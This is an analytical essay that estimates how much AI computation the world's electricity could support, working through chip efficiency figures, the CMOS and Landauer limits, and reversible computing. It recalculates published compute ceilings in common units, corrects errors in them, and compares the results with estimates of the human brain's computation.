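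If the world's energy supply stays close to today's, a few percent is a better estimate of AI's share in the early 2030s than the running example's 10 percent. Ten percent is possible later, but only if AI earns about $3.4 trillion a year, at present costs, or governments cover the shortfall. A third would require an economic change with no peacetime precedent.

The most useful number to watch is AI's revenue per MWh of electricity. The IEA reports that the major model providers' revenue grew fivefold in a year, while electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50 percent in 2025. This suggests that revenue per MWh roughly tripled, though it started low and other companies used much of the electricity. If revenue is still above about $1,200 per MWh once AI uses 3 or 4 percent of the world's electricity, builders will have the money and the motive to keep expanding towards a third.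 If revenue per MWh falls below the cost of new data centres before then, AI's share will probably level off at a few percent unless governments pay to raise it.

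## How much computation each joule could buy

A new data centre with 2026 chips can sustain about 10¹² operations in the 8-bit format FP8 for each joule it draws. Estimates for later computers reach more than seven orders of magnitude higher, so a compute ceiling depends far more on the efficiency assumed than on the AI share assumed. The table lists the options in ascending order, all for 8-bit operations.

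| Efficiency | FP8 operations per joule | Where the joule is counted | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained, 2026 chips | 10¹² | Whole site | What a power supply could do within a few years |
| Peak, 2026 chips | 9.7 × 10¹² | Chip | Comparing one chip with another |
| CMOS ceiling | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | Arithmetic circuits | Ceilings a decade or more away, if chips stay the same in kind |
| Landauer limit | 3 × 10¹⁹ | Erased bits | What no ordinary computer could ever exceed |
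| Reversible computing | No fixed limit | – | Checking whether an argument depends on the Landauer limit |

The three figures below the first row leave out cooling, idle time and other losses. Today those losses reduce the computation per joule by about a factor of ten, and a realistic estimate for future chips should allow for a similar reduction.

### The peak of a 2026 chip

Nvidia's newest AI chip, Rubin, is now ramping up to full production. NVIDIA's data sheet from June 2026 gives a peak FP8 speed of 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and, for one configuration, assumes a power of 1,800 watts per chip:

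17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ÷ 1,800 W ≈ 9.7 × 10¹² FLOP/J

The same division gives 2.2 × 10¹² in FP16 and 1.9 × 10¹³ in FP4. The data sheet is preliminary, and Sharma puts the chip's power at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, so the true peaks could be a fifth lower.

The data sheet also lists 50 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP4, compared with the 35 × 10¹⁵ used here. This "sparse" figure counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. A model reaches the higher speed only if enough of its numbers are zero, so the lower, "dense" figure is the safer choice.

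Sharma's table of efficiencies uses sparse figures, and one of them seems to be double what it should be. The table gives Nvidia's previous chip, the B200, 4 × 10¹³ FP4 operations per joule. But Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, put the company's newest chip in late 2024 at 20 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, according to the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025). At the power Sharma uses, about a kilowatt, that is 2 × 10¹³ operations per joule. With that figure, Rubin is about 1.4 times as efficient as the B200 in sparse FP4, whereas Sharma's table makes it look less efficient.

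Much of the recent progress has come from shorter number formats. Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40 percent more efficient each year, which would mean an almost fourfold gain over the four years between the H100 and Rubin. Between those two chips, FP16 efficiency rose only 1.6-fold, from 1.4 × 10¹² to 2.2 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. Dally told the National Academies workshop that chips had "largely mined out" the gains from number formats and that smaller transistors were unlikely to help much. He expected the next gains to come from skipping calculations with zeros. The workshop's proceedings also cite a research chip that reached 9.6 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, five times Rubin's dense FP4 peak, so better designs could still improve efficiency.

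### From peak to sustained work

Epoch AI's ratio of 2.5 between facility power and chip power brings Rubin's 1,800 watts to 4,500, with no further deduction for PUE.

Nvidia's current product page implies a lower overhead. It lists 40,000 Rubin chips for a 100-megawatt site, or 2,500 watts each, which gives a peak of 7 × 10¹² FP8 operations per joule. Nvidia doesn't specify whether the 100 megawatts include cooling. If they don't, the operations per joule must be divided by the site's PUE. EPFL, a Swiss technical university, puts PUE at about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.54 for the world's data centres on average, barely changed from 1.58 in 2018. Better cooling can't raise the ceiling much, since a site with a PUE of 1.2 would gain only 20 percent by eliminating every loss that PUE measures.

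The other large correction is for utilisation. Litowitz and colleagues' range of 45 to 55 percent looks high compared with recent measurements. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on a group of Nvidia's own large clusters averaged about 20 percent over two weeks, well below the 35 to 50 percent that engineers consider healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported their utilisation, and some of those reports were wrong. One job reported 54 percent when counters on the chips showed 26 percent, because its software had overcounted the operations.

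The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar figure for a recent training run on Nvidia's B300 chips. The run reached 21 percent of the dense peak in BF16, a 16-bit format, and 18 percent once the slow periods after restarts were included. A utilisation of 30 percent is therefore somewhat optimistic, though well-run sites can exceed it. With Epoch AI's overhead, Rubin would sustain:

9.7 × 10¹² × 0.30 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP/J in FP8

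This supports Sharma's value of 10¹², which roughly allows for the same losses. But that value holds only for 8-bit work. The same calculation gives 2.7 × 10¹¹ in FP16 and 2.3 × 10¹² in FP4. Sharma's value also describes new sites, and most of the chips now running are older and less efficient.

The running example can use 10¹² FLOP per joule, because supplying AI with 326 gigawatts would require mostly new sites. The FLOP-per-joule figure already includes cooling, so the PUE in the formula should be 1.

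The calculation is slightly pessimistic in one respect, because chips at low utilisation draw less than their rated power, though power falls much less than utilisation. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, measured almost 3,000 training runs on six types of chip. A chip processing one text at a time drew about 60 percent as much power as when it processed 128, even though its utilisation fell below 1.3 percent. If a site's computers draw 71 percent of their capacity on average, as in a typical American AI data centre, the sustained figure rises from 1.2 × 10¹² to 1.6 × 10¹².

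Utilisation and peak speed must also refer to the same number format. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) describes training in FP4 but reports its speed as a percentage of the chip's 16-bit peak. Multiplying such a percentage by Rubin's FP4 peak would overstate the computation almost ninefold.

### The cost of moving data

Utilisation is low partly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory, and fetching the data also takes energy. Ho and colleagues list typical energy use of about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for an FP16 operation and 5 picojoules for reading one bit from memory. Reading a 16-bit number therefore takes 80 picojoules, about as much as 530 operations.

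This matters most when a language model writes text. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and it uses each weight in only two operations, a multiplication and an addition. If the chip served one user at a time, reading the weights would use 40 picojoules per operation, which alone would limit the chip to 2.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per joule. Operators reduce the energy per operation by handling requests in batches, so that one reading of the weights serves the whole batch. With these figures, a batch would need about 270 requests before arithmetic used as much energy as reading the weights.

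Measurements with small batches are correspondingly poor. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes judging AI systems by their energy per token, gives about 3.5 joules per token for a model with around 65 billion weights, running in FP16 on H100 chips with a batch of eight. Two operations per weight make 1.3 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so the efficiency is:

1.3 × 10¹¹ ÷ 3.5 J ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/J

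That is less than 3 percent of the H100's peak. Storing the weights in 4 bits reduced the energy to about 1.2 joules per token. Commercial services can use much larger batches, so this figure is low for AI in general, but it shows that 10¹² is easier to sustain in training than in answering users.

Chips also draw more power while waiting than their low utilisation would suggest. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that Nvidia's chips drew 45 to 60 percent of their rated power while generating text. AMD's MI-300 and chips from Cerebras and SambaNova drew 75 to 100 percent.

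Speakers at the National Academies workshop disagreed about whether moving data or computing uses more energy. Vivienne Sze of MIT said that moving data uses far more, while Dally said that most of the energy now goes to computing. Both can be right for different work, since training and large batches reuse each number many times and small batches do not.

Faster memory can therefore improve real efficiency without changing peak efficiency. NVIDIA projects that Rubin will produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation, far more than the 1.4-fold rise in peak FP4 efficiency. At least one of its comparisons overstates Rubin's advantage by comparing sparse FP4 on Rubin with dense FP4 on the older chip. NVIDIA has also lowered Rubin's stated memory speed since June, from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second, but has not changed its stated peak arithmetic speed.

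Memory traffic needs no separate deduction from the sustained figure. Utilisation already reflects the time spent waiting, and the chip's rated power includes the memory packaged with it. What remains to be deducted depends on the starting figure:

| Starting figure | Losses already included | Losses still to deduct |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed ÷ chip power | None | Utilisation, other equipment, cooling |
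| Peak speed ÷ whole-site power | Other equipment, cooling | Utilisation |
| Joules per token, measured at the chip | Utilisation, memory traffic | Other equipment, cooling |
| Sharma's 10¹² FLOP/J | All of these | None |

### The ceiling for CMOS chips

Ho and colleagues estimated how far today's kind of chip could improve by adding up the least energy that a 4-bit operation might need. Some of it switches transistors, and the rest charges the wires between them:

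energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Here Q is the energy needed to switch one transistor, and N is the number of transistors switched and, by assumption, the number of wires charged. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire (the charge it stores per volt), L is the length of each wire and V is the voltage. Nobody knows the best values that engineers will reach, so each input is a range.

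| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | About 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit, for reliability |
| N | 30 to 3,000 | A bare 4-bit multiplier, up to one with heavy control circuitry |
| C | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m | A tenth of today's value, up to today's |
| L | 12.5 to 190 nm | The smallest plausible transistors, up to an industry forecast for 2037 |
| V | 0.1 to 0.6 V | The lowest practical voltage, up to an industry forecast |

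Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules for the transistors and 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the wires, or about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew many random combinations from the ranges and got a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule. This is about half the estimate from the middle values, because a single large energy term makes the total large even when the other terms are small.

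The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so the ceiling could easily be as low as 9 × 10¹⁴ or as high as 2.4 × 10¹⁶. The paper gives a best case for wires of 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, but the inputs multiply out to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. This error should not affect the final estimate, which comes from sampling the inputs.

Under the rule that energy rises with the square of a number's length, the FP16 ceiling is 2.9 × 10¹⁴, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. Rubin has used up some of that room:

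| Format | Rubin's dense peak (FLOP/J) | CMOS ceiling (FLOP/J) | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 130-fold |
| FP8 | 9.7 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 120-fold |
| FP4 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 240-fold |

Going from 16 bits to 4 gains Rubin only a factor of nine, while the rule predicts sixteen, so either the rule is too generous or chip designers can still get more out of FP4. At 40 percent a year, a 120-fold improvement would take 14 years, but Dally thinks the gains from number formats are nearly exhausted, which suggests it would take longer.

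Memory is the main reason to doubt that whole computers could approach this ceiling. The estimate includes the wires inside the arithmetic unit but not access to external memory. At 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, reading one 4-bit number from today's memory would take as much energy as about 90,000 operations. Memory would have to use far less energy, or chips would have to reuse each number tens of thousands of times. Chips that compute inside the memory could avoid much of this energy use, but the estimate excludes them.

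Ho and colleagues' online summary puts the remaining room for energy-efficiency gains at 50- to 1,000-fold over 2023 chips, and it includes no later revision. The estimate remains a reasonable central value for long-range ceilings, as long as users include its factor-of-five uncertainty in their results.

### The Landauer limit

The energy needed to erase a bit is at least k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K:

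1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J per bit

One joule can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. An arithmetic operation erases several bits, so the limit in FLOP is lower. Forethought reasons that an 8-bit operation loses 8 bits, because it takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, and allows a little more for intermediate steps. With ten erasures per operation and the number of bits rounded down to 3 × 10²⁰, the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, about 25,000 times the CMOS ceiling for 8-bit operations.

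Ordinary circuits would fall well short of Forethought's figure. The most efficient 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues considered switches about 30 transistors per operation, so under the square rule an 8-bit multiplier would switch about 120. They also expect that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy, because random heat would otherwise flip it. If every switch lost that much energy, the limit would be between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per joule. Forethought's figure is still useful as an upper bound, but reaching it would require circuits that erase almost no information during the computation.

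Forethought's 6.5 orders of magnitude of possible improvement start from 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which is close to Rubin's FP8 peak. A new site can sustain 10¹², so the same limit is 7.5 orders of magnitude above it, but gaining the extra factor of ten would require eliminating today's losses from cooling, idle time and supporting equipment.

### Reversible computing

Reversible computers avoid the Landauer limit by not erasing information. An ordinary AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one, so its output is often not enough to work out the inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. For example, it can take in bits A and B, and put out A and a bit that shows whether A and B differ. Applying the same gate again restores B.

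Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) show in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that such gates can copy any number of bits into blank memory with arbitrarily little heat if they run slowly enough. But copying uses up blank memory, so a computer that runs for years has to reuse its memory, and if it clears that memory by erasing it, the Landauer limit applies again.

The physicist Charles Bennett found a way around this in 1973. The computer works out an answer, copies it, and runs the calculation backwards, which returns the working memory to its blank state without erasing it. This roughly doubles the number of operations and requires enough memory to hold the intermediate results. Saving only some of these results takes less memory but more recomputation.

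The larger drawback of reversible chips is that they must run slowly to save energy. An ordinary chip turns the energy stored in its circuits into heat at each step, while a reversible chip would move the charge gradually and recover most of that energy. The loss per operation is then roughly proportional to speed, so a gate running at a tenth of the speed would waste about a tenth as much energy per operation. Doing the same work per second would take ten times as many gates, plus the extra ones needed to preserve the inputs. Leakage also limits the savings, because slower transistors leak current for longer during each operation.

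Using more hardware to save energy is a poor trade while chips cost far more than the power they use. It would become attractive if chips became very cheap and energy stayed scarce. Ho and colleagues note that chip makers would have to redesign their circuits substantially to keep signals synchronized. The formula can't use a single efficiency for reversible computers, because their efficiency depends on how much hardware their owners could afford and how slowly they were willing to run it.

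## Published ceilings on total AI compute, recalculated

The running example now has a value for every factor in the formula. World electricity consumption averages 3.26 terawatts, AI's share is 10 percent, and new data centres with 2026 chips sustain about 10¹² FP8 operations per joule. That efficiency already allows for cooling, so the PUE is 1:

3.26 × 10¹² W × 0.1 × 10¹² FLOP/J ÷ 1 ≈ 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP/s

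A year at that rate comes to 1.0 × 10³¹ FLOP. Published ceilings on AI computation are between 60 times and 270 billion times higher. Some of that gap comes from larger power budgets, but most comes from different assumptions about chips.

### The running example with different chips

The same 326 gigawatts can give very different answers, depending on the number format, the losses and the generation of chip.

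| Chips and losses | Format | FLOP/s from 326 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 chips, sustained | FP16 | 8.8 × 10²² |
| 2026 chips, sustained | FP8 | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2026 chips, sustained | FP4 | 7.5 × 10²³ |
| 2026 chips, sparse peak, no losses | FP4 | 9.1 × 10²⁴ |
| CMOS ceiling, today's losses | FP8 | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| CMOS ceiling, PUE of 1.2, no other losses | FP4 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

The bottom row is about 3,900 times the sustained FP8 figure. Better chips account for a factor of 120, and switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 8 comes from assuming that chips never wait for data and that the ordinary processors and network gear alongside them use no power. The only overhead the row still includes is cooling and power conversion, through the PUE of 1.2. The better long-range ceiling is 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s, because it includes the tenfold losses that data centres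 have today.

*GATE* cites a 2023 estimate that all the world's AI hardware could do at most 10²² FLOP/s. The running example's compute is 33 times that, even with 2026 chips.

Litowitz and colleagues count in tokens instead of FLOP. They compare the world's supply of tokens with its demand, as the physicist David MacKay did for energy. At their rate of 44,500 tokens per person per day from 65 TWh a year, the running example's 2,860 TWh could produce almost 2 million tokens each per day. Counting in tokens avoids the problem of number formats, but the total depends on the size of the model. Their figures imply about 1.8 joules per token, which at 10¹² FLOP per joule is enough to run a model that uses about 900 billion weights for each token. A model a tenth of that size could produce roughly ten times as many tokens from the same electricity.

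### Four ceilings in the same units

The table converts the four published estimates to FLOP/s. *GATE* and *Explosive growth from AI automation* give yearly totals, Sharma gives a rate per second, and Forethought gives only multiples of the compute AI had in early 2025. The last column recalculates each estimate with the same power but with chips at the CMOS ceiling of 1.2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per joule, assuming no losses.

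| Estimate | Power for AI | Operations per joule | Ceiling (FLOP/s) | With the same chips (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 3.3 × 10¹¹ W | 10¹² | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Sharma, all present energy use | 2 × 10¹³ W | 10¹² | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁸ |
| *GATE*, low end | 1.6 × 10¹³ W | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁸ |
| *GATE*, central | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ W | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 6.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.9 × 10³⁰ |
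| *Explosive growth from AI automation* | Not stated | Not stated | 3.2 × 10³² | – |
| *GATE*, high end | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ W | 10¹⁷ | 1.6 × 10³⁴ | 1.9 × 10³² |
| Forethought | 1.0 to 2.9 × 10¹⁵ W | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.9 to 8.8 × 10³⁴ | 1.2 to 3.5 × 10³⁰ |

Sharma's ceiling is based on AI using all the energy that people now use, so a 10 percent share would lower it to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. That is still six times the running example, which has the same share and chips, entirely because Sharma's figure uses primary energy instead of electricity.

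*GATE*'s central figure multiplies its heat budget by the CMOS ceiling for 4-bit operations:

5 × 10²² J a year × 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J = 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year

This formula has no AI share because its entire energy budget is for computing, and all other energy use is additional. It also leaves out the price of electricity. *GATE* assumes elsewhere that electricity could eventually fall to one cent per kilowatt-hour. At that price, the electricity for its ceiling would cost about $140 trillion a year, more than the world economy now produces.

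Forethought never states a total in FLOP, but its inputs are enough to work one out. Using 2025 electricity consumption as the starting point:

3.26 × 10¹² W × 3,000 × (0.1 to 0.3) × 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J ≈ 2.9 to 8.8 × 10³⁴ FLOP/s

This figure covers only the Earth. Adding Forethought's nine orders of magnitude for solar power in space would raise it to around 10⁴³ or 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s.

### What 10⁴⁰ FLOP a year would require

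*Explosive growth from AI automation* describes 10⁴⁰ FLOP a year on Earth as seeming feasible "based only on fundamental physical limits". This figure is harder to check because the paper doesn't give a power supply or an efficiency. A reader can only work out which combinations of the two would produce it.

The sunlight that reaches the Earth in a year carries about 5.5 × 10²⁴ joules, or 5,474,000 exajoules in the model that DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes. To perform 10⁴⁰ FLOP with that energy, computers would need an efficiency of 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. If they could use only the 70 percent that the Earth absorbs, they would need 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. The table gives the efficiency needed for smaller energy supplies.

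| Energy supply | Joules a year | FLOP per joule needed | How that compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight the Earth intercepts | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | Between the FP8 and FP4 CMOS ceilings |
| Panels on all land | 1.7 × 10²³ | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 50 times the FP8 CMOS ceiling |
| *GATE*'s heat budget | 5 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 170 times the FP8 CMOS ceiling |
| Today's primary energy | 6 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | About half the Landauer limit |
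| Today's electricity | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ | Three times the Landauer limit |

A total of 10⁴⁰ FLOP a year could come from covering the planet in perfect solar panels to power the best ordinary chips, which would take all the sunlight from farms, forests and oceans. The same total could also come from a world that uses no more energy than today but has computers close to the limit of what physics allows. Nobody knows how to build such computers.

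Physics also permits more than 10⁴⁰. Computers running at the Landauer limit on all the sunlight that reaches the Earth could perform 1.6 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP a year, and reversible computers might do more. The paper uses a low figure because that is the cautious choice, and the figure only has to be large enough to show that physics won't stop growth this century. It is an example of what might be feasible and wasn't meant as an upper bound.

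Epoch AI researchers wrote both this paper and *GATE*, whose central ceiling is fifty times lower. The two figures don't conflict, because *GATE* considers only CMOS chips and limits heat to what its modellers thought the planet could tolerate, while the earlier paper sets neither condition.

### Why the ceilings differ

Sharma's ceiling and Forethought's differ by more than nine orders of magnitude. If both are calculated with the same chips, they differ by a factor of 50 to 150, or about two orders of magnitude. Assumptions about efficiency therefore explain about seven of the nine orders of magnitude.

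*GATE* and Forethought have the closest power figures in the table, though they reach them by unrelated methods. *GATE* allows AI 1.6 PW, which is 1 percent of its figure for the heat that the Earth gives off. Forethought allows 1.0 to 2.9 PW, which is 10 to 30 percent of the electricity that solar power might supply. Their compute ceilings still differ by a factor of 4,600 to 14,000, almost entirely because Forethought uses the Landauer limit and *GATE* uses the CMOS ceiling. The agreement on power is partly luck, since both percentages are rough guesses, but it suggests that anyone refining these ceilings should work on the chip assumptions before the energy assumptions.

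Forethought also gives a lower figure for chips of today's kind, an efficiency improvement of about 200-fold. Starting from its 10¹³ FLOP per joule, this gives 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule and a ceiling of 2 to 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP/s. The top of that range is just below *GATE*'s central value. The 200-fold figure is somewhat too high here because Ho and colleagues measured it from the H100's 16-bit efficiency of 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. The possible improvement from 10¹³ in 8-bit operations is about 120-fold, so the difference is small.

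AI's share of world electricity matters least. Forethought's range for it spans a factor of three, and even raising it from the running example's 10 percent to 100 percent would add only one order of magnitude.

The estimates also differ in their starting points, which affect how much room they leave for growth. *GATE* begins its simulations in 2025 with 10²⁸ FLOP a year for running AI, after reducing estimates of all the world's hardware to allow for chips that AI could not realistically use. Forethought's inputs imply 1 to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP a year, at least a hundred times more, partly because it counts every chip at close to its peak efficiency. AI compute could therefore grow by about ten orders of magnitude in *GATE* and twelve in Forethought, a much smaller difference than the one between their ceilings.

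Including better software would widen the gap between the ceilings again. *GATE* by default allows algorithms to become 10,000 times more efficient, while Forethought thinks they could improve by a factor of 10¹². That difference of eight orders of magnitude in effective compute is as large as almost any difference in the table, and energy calculations can't narrow it.

### Slips and mismatched units

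Several of the published calculations contain small errors. *GATE* gives the CMOS ceiling as 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule in a footnote and 5 × 10¹⁵ in its appendix. Both are rounded from the 4.7 × 10¹⁵ that Ho and colleagues estimated. The appendix multiplies 5 × 10¹⁵ by 5 × 10²² and reports 2 × 10³⁸, but the product is 2.5 × 10³⁸. The ends of the appendix's range can be reproduced only with 4 × 10¹⁵, so *GATE* probably used that number. The low end is 8 × 10³⁴ in the appendix's text and 8.6 × 10³⁴ in its table, presumably for a similar reason.

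These differences are too small to matter, and so is the mistake in *GATE*'s heat budget. Correcting it would raise the ceiling to about 3 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year. The appendix has a larger inconsistency in the greatest possible gain from algorithms, which is 10⁴ in the table and 10⁵ in the text below it. The ceiling on effective compute could therefore be 2 × 10⁴² or 2 × 10⁴³ FLOP a year.

The most important problem in *GATE* is that its starting point and its ceiling are in different units. The starting point uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for an H100, the chip's speed in 16-bit operations, while the ceiling counts 4-bit operations. The appendix gives a CMOS ceiling of only 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule at 16 bits, but *GATE* uses the 4-bit figure. Using the 16-bit figure throughout would lower the ceiling to 1.5 × 10³⁷ FLOP a year. If future data centres also had today's tenfold losses, the ceiling would be 1.5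 × 10³⁶, less than a hundredth of the published value.

One defence of the published figure is that AI developers have moved to shorter formats because their models lose little performance by it, so a 4-bit operation may one day do nearly as much useful work as a 16-bit one does now. If so, the change of format is itself a gain in efficiency, and a ceiling calculated from 16-bit chips should be labelled as including that gain.

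A ceiling calculated from Forethought's rounded summary is nine times too low. The summary rounds 300,000 down to five orders of magnitude and 3 million down to six, so multiplying them gives 10¹¹ instead of 9 × 10¹¹. The error is harmless in an essay whose conclusions run to 23 orders of magnitude, but it would matter to anyone who compared the result with *GATE*'s.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* gives two incompatible figures for human energy use as a share of the sunlight reaching Earth. Its section on physical limits gives 0.01 percent, which is right. Its section on bottlenecks puts the sunlight at 4.4 × 10¹⁶ watts and human energy use at 4 × 10¹³ watts, which makes the share 0.09 percent. That energy figure is about double the true value, and the sunlight figure is a quarter of what it should be. The sunlight error probably comes from multiplying the global average, 340 watts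 per square metre, by the area of the Earth's disc instead of its full surface. The paper concludes that energy use could grow by three orders of magnitude. Correct inputs would give almost four, which would strengthen its case.

The tenfold error in Ho and colleagues' best-case figure for wires looks like a typo, because a later passage in their paper has the right order of magnitude.

Sharma's use of primary energy matters more. Only about half of the 2 × 10¹³ watts would reach the chips after losses in power stations, so the ceiling for all present energy use should be close to 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

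### Combining the uncertainties

The ends of *GATE*'s range pair the lowest efficiency with the lowest energy supply, and the highest with the highest:

5 × 10²⁰ J × 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J = 8 × 10³⁴ FLOP

5 × 10²⁴ J × 10¹⁷ FLOP/J = 5 × 10⁴¹ FLOP

The low and high efficiencies are each two standard deviations from the central estimate. One standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, so they differ from it by 1.4 orders. The low and high energy supplies each differ from the central value by two orders. Combining the two low values or the two high values therefore gives a ceiling 3.4 orders below or above the central one, a total range of 6.8 orders.

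That is a very cautious way to combine two uncertain numbers. An efficiency at least two standard deviations above the middle has about a one-in-44 chance. If the extreme energy supply is equally unlikely, and the two are independent, the chance of both is about one in 1,900. Independent errors partly cancel, and the usual method is to square the distances, add them and take the square root:

√(1.4² + 2²) ≈ 2.4 orders of magnitude

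This gives a range of about 7 × 10³⁵ to 5 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP a year, or 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³³ FLOP/s. The range spans 4.9 orders of magnitude, which is still enormous but almost a hundred times narrower than the published range.

The errors may not be independent, however. An economy advanced enough to build near-perfect chips might also be better at building solar farms, which would make high values occur together. Or efficient chips might reduce the need for power, which would make high efficiency go with low energy. For a correlation r, the distance from the middle becomes:

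√(1.4² + 2² + 2 × r × 1.4 × 2)

| Correlation between chips and energy | Range from end to end |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.6 orders of magnitude |
| 0 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 6.8 |

Combining the extreme values of both inputs assumes that the inputs are perfectly correlated. That seems too strong, though some positive correlation is likely for ceilings in the distant future, when both inputs depend on the general level of technology.

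Ho and colleagues faced the same problem with the inputs to their CMOS estimate. Using the best value of every input gives about 10¹⁸ operations per joule and using the worst gives about 2 × 10¹³, a range of 4.7 orders of magnitude. They instead sampled each input at random, treating every part of its range as equally likely on a logarithmic scale. They suspected that the wires' capacitance, length and voltage were correlated but didn't know how strongly or in which direction, so they also drew the correlation's strength at random and reversed its direction half the time. The range within two standard deviations of their result spans 2.8 orders of magnitude. They call the method crude, but argue that ignoring possible correlations would have made them overconfident.

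Their approach suits physical quantities that nobody has measured yet. It suits *GATE*'s energy range less well, because the difference between today's energy use and all the planet's heat is mostly a choice about what to count, which no experiment can settle. It is clearer to state a fixed power budget and give a range only for the other quantities. With the budget fixed at 1 percent of the Earth's heat, *GATE*'s uncertainty about chips gives a ceiling between 8 × 10³⁶ and 5 × 10³⁹ FLOP a year, before any correction for number formats or losses.

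The running example's uncertainty is modest because its budget and share are fixed. Suppose that utilisation could be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the power used by other equipment by a factor of 1.4, and the electricity figure by a factor of 1.1. If all three errors push the ceiling in the same direction, it could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the errors are independent, applying the square-root rule to their logarithms gives a factor of 1.7, which puts the ceiling between about 1.9 and 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP/s.

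With chips at the CMOS ceiling, the largest uncertainty by far is their efficiency, where one standard deviation is a factor of five. Including an independent factor-of-two uncertainty in future losses raises the total only to a factor of 5.8, so the long-range figure of 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s could easily be as low as 7 × 10²⁴ or as high as 2 × 10²⁶. Measuring the world's electricity more accurately would not noticeably narrow that range.

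## How many human brains' worth of AI the ceilings allow

If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match one human brain, the running example's 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP/s would match about 330 million. The same computation could run about 33 billion copies of a medium-sized language model. Neither number is a count of workers, and both depend on inputs that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### How much computation a brain does

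Many of the published counts rest on one study, Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task a human brain can, given the right software.

He relied most on modelling the signals between brain cells. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Carlsmith assumed that a neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. He then allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal:

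10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second × 1 to 100 FLOP ≈ 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

One FLOP is enough for a simple model of a signal's effect on the next neuron, and the higher allowance leaves room for complications. Carlsmith thought this range would probably cover learning too. He expected the brain's other signals, many of them chemical, to add little because most are slower, rarer or less precise.

Scaling up from one part of the brain gives a wider range of estimates. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and estimated that it does 10⁹ calculations a second, which implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Comparing an image-recognition network with the visual cortex gives 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷, but Carlsmith called some of his inputs to that estimate "very made-up".

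The brain's energy use suggests an upper limit on its computation. At the Landauer limit, 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, enough for roughly 10²¹ 8-bit operations. Carlsmith didn't consider this limit conclusive, because the brain may not erase bits the way a chip does. His last method, which he only sketched, compares how fast brains and computers move information. One such comparison suggested 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less, and another suggested 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷.

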